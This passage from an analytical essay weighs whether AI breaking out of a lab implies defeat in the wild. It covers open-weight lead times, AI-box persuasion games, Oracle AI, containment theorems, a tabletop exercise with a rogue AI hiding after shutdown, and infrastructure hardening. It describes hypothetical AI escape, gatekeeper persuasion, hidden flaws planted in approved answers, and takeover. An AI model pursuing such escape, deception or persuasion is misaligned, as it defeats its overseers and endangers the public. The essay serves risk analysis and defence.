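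If the institute's estimate held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early November 2026. The institute warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in ability. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, did come close to other leading models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at developing exploits. Z.ai also gave defenders a small head start by delaying the release of the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model.

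The head start was probably too short for open-source software. Almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had not patched most of the flaws it had reported.

### Schneier's case against control

In his August essay, Schneier argues that a lead of only months makes control pointless. What an agent can do depends partly on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and its user. A cheap open model with a sophisticated harness can therefore match a frontier model with a simple one. He concludes that limits on who can use a model, export controls, mandatory kill switches and research pauses are futile. Most apply in only one country, and most don't reach models that people run on their own computers. He adds that restrictions deny defenders the best tools, and he wants the US government to promise not to ban models with sophisticated hacking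 skills.

Harnesses matter, as Schneier says, and the institute says it could have got somewhat more out of the open models with extra effort. But better harnesses may not close the whole gap. The institute found a larger lag on long attacks than on short tasks, and it counts Mythos Preview's results among the largest jumps it has seen. Even if Schneier (2026) is right in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws, it could still be better at carrying out a whole attack.

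The measurements broadly support his claim that the lead is a matter of months, but it doesn't follow that control is futile. Suppose 900 hospitals need to prepare, and 100 finish each month. The table shows how many are still unprepared when attackers get the capability, and the total months of exposure across all the hospitals.

| Lead | Hospitals still unprepared | Total months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
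| None (the weights escape) | 900 | 4,050 |
| 3 months | 600 | 1,800 |
| 6 months | 300 | 450 |
| 9 months or more | 0 | 0 |

A three-month lead covers only a third of the preparation time but removes more than half of the exposure, because most hospitals are unprepared in the first months. A short lead therefore makes containment more urgent, since losing the weights would take away the little time hospitals have to prepare. The benefit would be smaller if the hospitals attackers most wanted to reach were also the last to prepare.

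Trying to keep a capability from criminals forever is futile, as Schneier and Toner agree. But Schneier also wants defenders to have the best AI. If attackers get the same model on the same day, defenders have no head start, and they may be slower to put the model to use. The Next Web quotes a critic of open release who says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

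His strongest point is that restrictions can deprive defenders of AI help, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it investigate the July attack. Project Glasswing started with about 50 partners and later added around 150 organisations, which still leaves out almost every hospital and water company. A restriction could therefore increase *D* as well as *L*. If it lengthened the lead by three months but delayed hospitals' preparations by four, hospitals would be exposed for a month longer.

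This is a good reason to give many more defenders access, and developers have begun to do so. Anthropic lets vetted security professionals use its models without certain safeguards. Each new user makes a leak or misuse a little more likely, but an organisation with no access has to wait for others to find and fix its flaws.

### Anthropic's training delay

Developers can also try to gain time by slowing down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

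The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

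The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small largely because Anthropic's staff can continue other research during the six weeks, running experiments and developing new methods, and then use what they learn when training starts.

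Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland predicts that if the company did this throughout the period of fastest progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that a wait achieves little because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

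Competition limits the effect further. If the nearest rival is two months behind, Anthropic can delay the first appearance of a capability by at most two months, however long it waits.

Slowing only the leader can shorten its lead. Suppose an open-weight developer will reach some capability in six months whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic would have reached it today but takes six weeks longer, its partners have four and a half months to prepare instead of six. They would lose less time if the open-weight developer learns from Anthropic's models, because it would then be delayed too. If the real delay is only a few days, they lose very little time either way.

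The six weeks could still be worthwhile if they make the weights more secure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the weights escape or someone steals them as soon as the model exists. With *D* = 9 and *L* = 6, the expected exposure is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 months. If better security halves that chance, the expected exposure falls to 3.6 months. This reduces exposure by about 18 days, several times as much as the delay itself is likely to.

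Slowing every developer would do much more. If all of them, including those that release open-weight models, worked at half speed, a six-month lead would last 12 months, and hospitals that needed 9 months would be ready in time. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to make such a slowdown possible. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. Lifland believes making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter, so he thinks China would probably have to take part.

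## If the AI is far more capable than its opponents

Lead time helps only if defenders can do something useful with it. Hospitals can repair their software before criminals get a better hacking model, but perhaps no preparation would save them from an AI that could outwit every government. Many people who fear AI in the wild have an AI like that in mind. So even if failure in the lab doesn't imply failure in the wild for the models of 2026, it could for much more capable ones.

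### Three levels of ability

An AI about as good as skilled people gets out of a lab because somebody left a gap or wasn't watching. The world has lived with skilled criminals and spies for a long time, so the AI would need more than skill to defeat it, most likely numbers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists advantages AI has over people that grow with computing power. For example, its owner can copy it exactly, memories included, and the copies can share what each has learned. A thousand tireless copies of a good hacker are far more dangerous than one good hacker. But an escaped AI would have to find hardware to run those copies, which it didn't need for the escape. The lab and the world would fail for different reasons, so a breakout by an AI at this level is little evidence that it could defeat the world.

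It is harder to say whether an AI that surpasses every individual expert is far more capable than its opponents. It can find routes out of a lab that the staff hadn't thought of and flaws in a hospital's network that nobody there knew about. To that extent, the lab and the hospital would fail for the same reason. But groups of experts can do things that none of their members could do alone, and defenders can also use AI. A developer testing its newest model may have no equally capable model to guard it with. Defenders outside the lab won't have equally capable AI if the weights escape on the first day, but they may have it by the time they face such an attacker if the weights stay in the lab.

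AI systems in late 2026 are better at some skills than others. Genewein and colleagues mention systems that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of Linux and drafted patches for them. In October, OpenAI's AI did something no human expert had managed when it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain logic puzzles. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Yet METR found the agents of early 2026 weak at strategy and stealth, which matter more in a campaign against a whole country than in an escape from a sandbox.

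At the highest level of capability, an AI outmatches all human institutions and their AI systems combined. Containment in the lab and defense in the wild would then both fail because no person or machine on the defending side could keep up.

Most definitions of superintelligence don't require an AI to be far more capable than all its opponents combined. Genewein and colleagues reserve "ASI" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and that works at least ten times faster. Even such a system might not be ahead of all its opponents combined, because real defenders would have AI, which the experts in the definition lack. If five companies each had an ASI and one went rogue, it would still face the other four, provided those four worked for the defenders.

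### When both defences fail

If an AI is more capable than all its opponents combined, people who fail to contain it in the lab will probably also fail against it outside. But the reason to expect this is the AI's capability, not the lab's failure. In the threshold model, a breakout shows only that the AI's ability has reached *L*, and a much weaker AI might have reached *L* too.

Suppose that before a breakout, observers give a new AI a 60% chance of being as capable as skilled people, a 30% chance of being more capable than every expert, and a 10% chance of being more capable than everyone combined. The table shows how a breakout should change the 10% figure. All the numbers are invented.

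| | Poorly run lab | Well-run lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breakout if the AI is on a par with skilled people | 50% | 1% |
| If it is ahead of every expert | 90% | 20% |
| If it is ahead of everyone together | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that it is ahead of everyone together, after a breakout | 15% | 60% |

The breakout from the well-run lab is alarming because a weaker AI would rarely have managed it.

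People who expect superintelligent AI to defeat the world may be right, but the July breakout adds little to their case. Their case depends much more on how fast AI is improving and whether anyone can give it the right aims. For the same reason, showing that OpenAI's sandbox was badly run doesn't refute them.

### The AI-box experiments

Persuasion is the best candidate for a single skill that would let an AI both escape a lab and defeat its opponents outside. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence confined to a text channel would talk its keeper into releasing it. Some people replied that nothing anyone typed could persuade them to release an AI, so he offered to play the AI against them.

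The first two games took place in 2002, in private text chats that had to last at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, would win $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for not letting the AI out. Under the rules Yudkowsky followed and later wrote down, the gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. The AI's player could not offer real money, and could not win by a trick, because the gatekeeper had to decide voluntarily to let the AI out. Neither player could reveal what they had said unless both agreed.

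Yudkowsky won both games. His *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped.

Yudkowsky's wins are a good answer to anyone who thinks a determined person can't be persuaded, since he is not a superintelligence. But they can't show how often persuasion would work, and Yudkowsky himself called the results anecdotal. Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been typical people, which they weren't. Because the conversations are secret, nobody can check what changed the gatekeepers' minds. One of them might have given in to publicise the dangers of AI, a reason that would not apply to someone guarding a real AI.

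The rules also gave one person sole power to release the AI and did not let that person consult colleagues. A developer can instead require several employees to agree. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of persuading any one employee, and that each decides independently. The chance that it gets out is about 99% if any one of five employees can release it, but about 8% if all five have to agree. The 8% figure may be too low, because an argument that works on one employee may work on the rest. But every employee who refuses can also raise the alarm.

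The inference from the lab to the wild is most convincing when the AI is far more capable than its opponents. An AI that can persuade researchers who expect it to try could probably persuade a hospital receptionist. But defeating the world is a bigger task than persuading a receptionist, because the AI would have to deceive many people for a long time without any of them reporting it. In the British institute's tests, a single software maintainer stopped an agent's malicious code by refusing it.

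### An AI that only answers questions

If people are the weak point, a developer could allow its AI only to answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examine this design, which they call an Oracle AI, and criticise various methods of controlling it. They conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

But people ask an Oracle questions in order to act on its answers, so it can affect the outside world without leaving its box. Suppose it designs a repair for a power grid's software, and the repair contains a flaw that no human expert can find. The developer approves the repair and the power company installs it. Both have failed for the same reason, since neither could check the answer. Anyone who watches only for breakouts would miss this danger.

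### The computability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that total containment is impossible in principle, whatever the quality of the lab. They build on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. No program can look at every possible program and its input and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The proof in a 2016 draft of the paper has four steps:

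1. Suppose a perfect checker existed, which could read any program and its input and always say whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input. Write a new program that first runs *T* on that input, cut off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never gets to the harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

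The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that has to be right about every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces the core of the argument to a result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which likewise rules out only procedures that work for all programs. Many particular programs are easy to judge, such as a harmless one that prints "hello" and stops.

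Harder cases can also be solved, although no method can settle every case. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote their draft, nobody knew which program with five internal states wrote the most symbols before stopping, and about 40 candidates remained unresolved. Mathematicians settled the five-state case in 2024.

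The paper also uses "containable" in an unusual sense, which requires a control strategy to block the AI when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A lab that blocked everything would fail this test, even though nothing would get out. So a developer can block whatever it can't show to be safe without contradicting the theorem, though this would also block many harmless answers.

Developers can also try to build an AI that is easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide for every AI whether it is aligned, but show in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers could assemble provably aligned AIs from operations already proved to be aligned. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would help, because such proofs work for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, whereas a superintelligence would take in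 the state of the whole world. This is a serious practical objection, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without proof of safety but are confident enough in them for practical purposes. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. But because the theorem applies equally to both, it can't show that the superintelligence is more likely to escape. It also doesn't help us compare the lab with the wild, because nobody in either place can have a perfect checker.

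### A game lost after the shutdown

David Krueger, who asked for proof that no copy of the July models had left OpenAI, has described losing to a rogue AI in a tabletop exercise in Washington. The players included well-known AI thinkers and former officials, and the exercise was based on *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very fast AI progress. Everyone could see that the AI had gone rogue, and the players responded by shutting AI down internationally, even unplugging the servers. But the shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers around the world.

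Krueger thinks the shutdown was part of the problem, because the players had switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with the one in hiding. Carlsmith's *Option control* sets out the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is true, this mistake would be fatal. The strategy-stealing assumption has a similar weakness, since people need capable AI of their own to copy a hostile AI's strategies.

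Leaving the other AIs running is wise only if they are on the defenders' side. Suppose defenders would win 80% of the time with the help of trustworthy AI, 30% of the time with no AI, and 5% of the time if the AI they relied on turned against them. They should keep it running only if the chance that it is trustworthy exceeds one in three. If the rogue AI is a copy of the model that everyone else uses, that chance may be low. Krueger also worries that, under this policy, people might have to hand the whole fight to AI systems that act too fast to supervise, and keep building stronger ones in case a rogue AI is still hiding.

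The defeat is weaker evidence than it sounds. The players largely agreed at the end that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, but they didn't play out the takeover. The scenario also assumed that the AI could survive on a few scattered computers, and whether a real one could do so is one of the main points in dispute.

An exercise can't settle this, however well somebody plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a similar game, where each 30-minute round stood for a few months. He says his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's would be. A game can make the AI too weak, because a person plans its moves, or too strong, because the organisers decide which of its moves work.

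Exercises are much better at exposing gaps on the human side. Krueger's players found that a shutdown took months even when people agreed on it, and that they had no good plan for copies that survived. The officials in Smith and colleagues' exercise also lacked a plan. Governments can act on such findings without knowing how likely the scenario is.

### Hardening the world against superhuman AI

Some researchers think people could protect the most important systems even from an AI smarter than all the defenders. Genewein and colleagues stress that physics and mathematics would still limit what a superintelligence could know and do. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, want to build defences on those limits. Vermeer found no reliable way to stop a rogue AI that had spread worldwide, but is more hopeful about safeguards put in place beforehand.

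They give the example of Alice, who wants to send Bob a secret message that an AI is trying to read. If the AI can find keys stored on their computers, Alice and Bob move the keys offline. They add shielding against stray radio signals, and codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once. If the coded message has four letters, one possible key turns it into "stay" and another, equally likely, turns it into "flee", so the AI can't work out which is right, however intelligent it is.

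Few defences are as solid as that. Many codes rely on problems that people only believe to be hard, and the machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that such beliefs can be wrong. Even a proof of hardness may protect less than it seems to. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that a problem can be hard in general while the particular case an attacker faces has some regularity that makes it easy. The same difference between general and particular cases weakens the computability argument, and here it hurts the defenders.

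The AI could also ignore the code and try to persuade Alice instead. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that a system can require several people to approve an action. They hope each layer of defence will make the AI use more time and computing power and give people another chance to notice it, though they don't promise that the defence will be perfect. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* still asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

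A published commentary on their report argues that many of the suggested safeguards have already failed against people. For instance, the Stuxnet malware reached computers that their owners had kept off the internet. The commentary also expresses doubt that anyone could harden everything an AI might turn into a weapon, from water supplies to self-driving cars, especially if AI improved quickly. Hardening existing systems also wouldn't stop an AI that invented a new kind of weapon. An AI might not need to defeat most defences if it could kill 1% of the world's people and frighten the rest into submission.

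These are strong objections to the idea that existing safeguards would be enough. But the same commentary says that hardening is worth pursuing and that the proposals about human persuasion are more promising. Successful hardening would work against any external AI, whereas a better sandbox at OpenAI would help only with OpenAI's models.

Hardening could also make some targets safer than any lab. A lab has to leave its AI some channel to the outside, but a dam doesn't have to give an AI any access. If its gates open only when two people on site turn them by hand, an AI has to persuade or deceive both, however good it is at hacking. The commentary recommends extending this principle by giving fewer people access to dangerous weapons and vital infrastructure, and requiring more of them to agree before anyone can use that access. It also recommends testing developers' models for their ability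 to manipulate people, since that ability would determine how many people need to agree.
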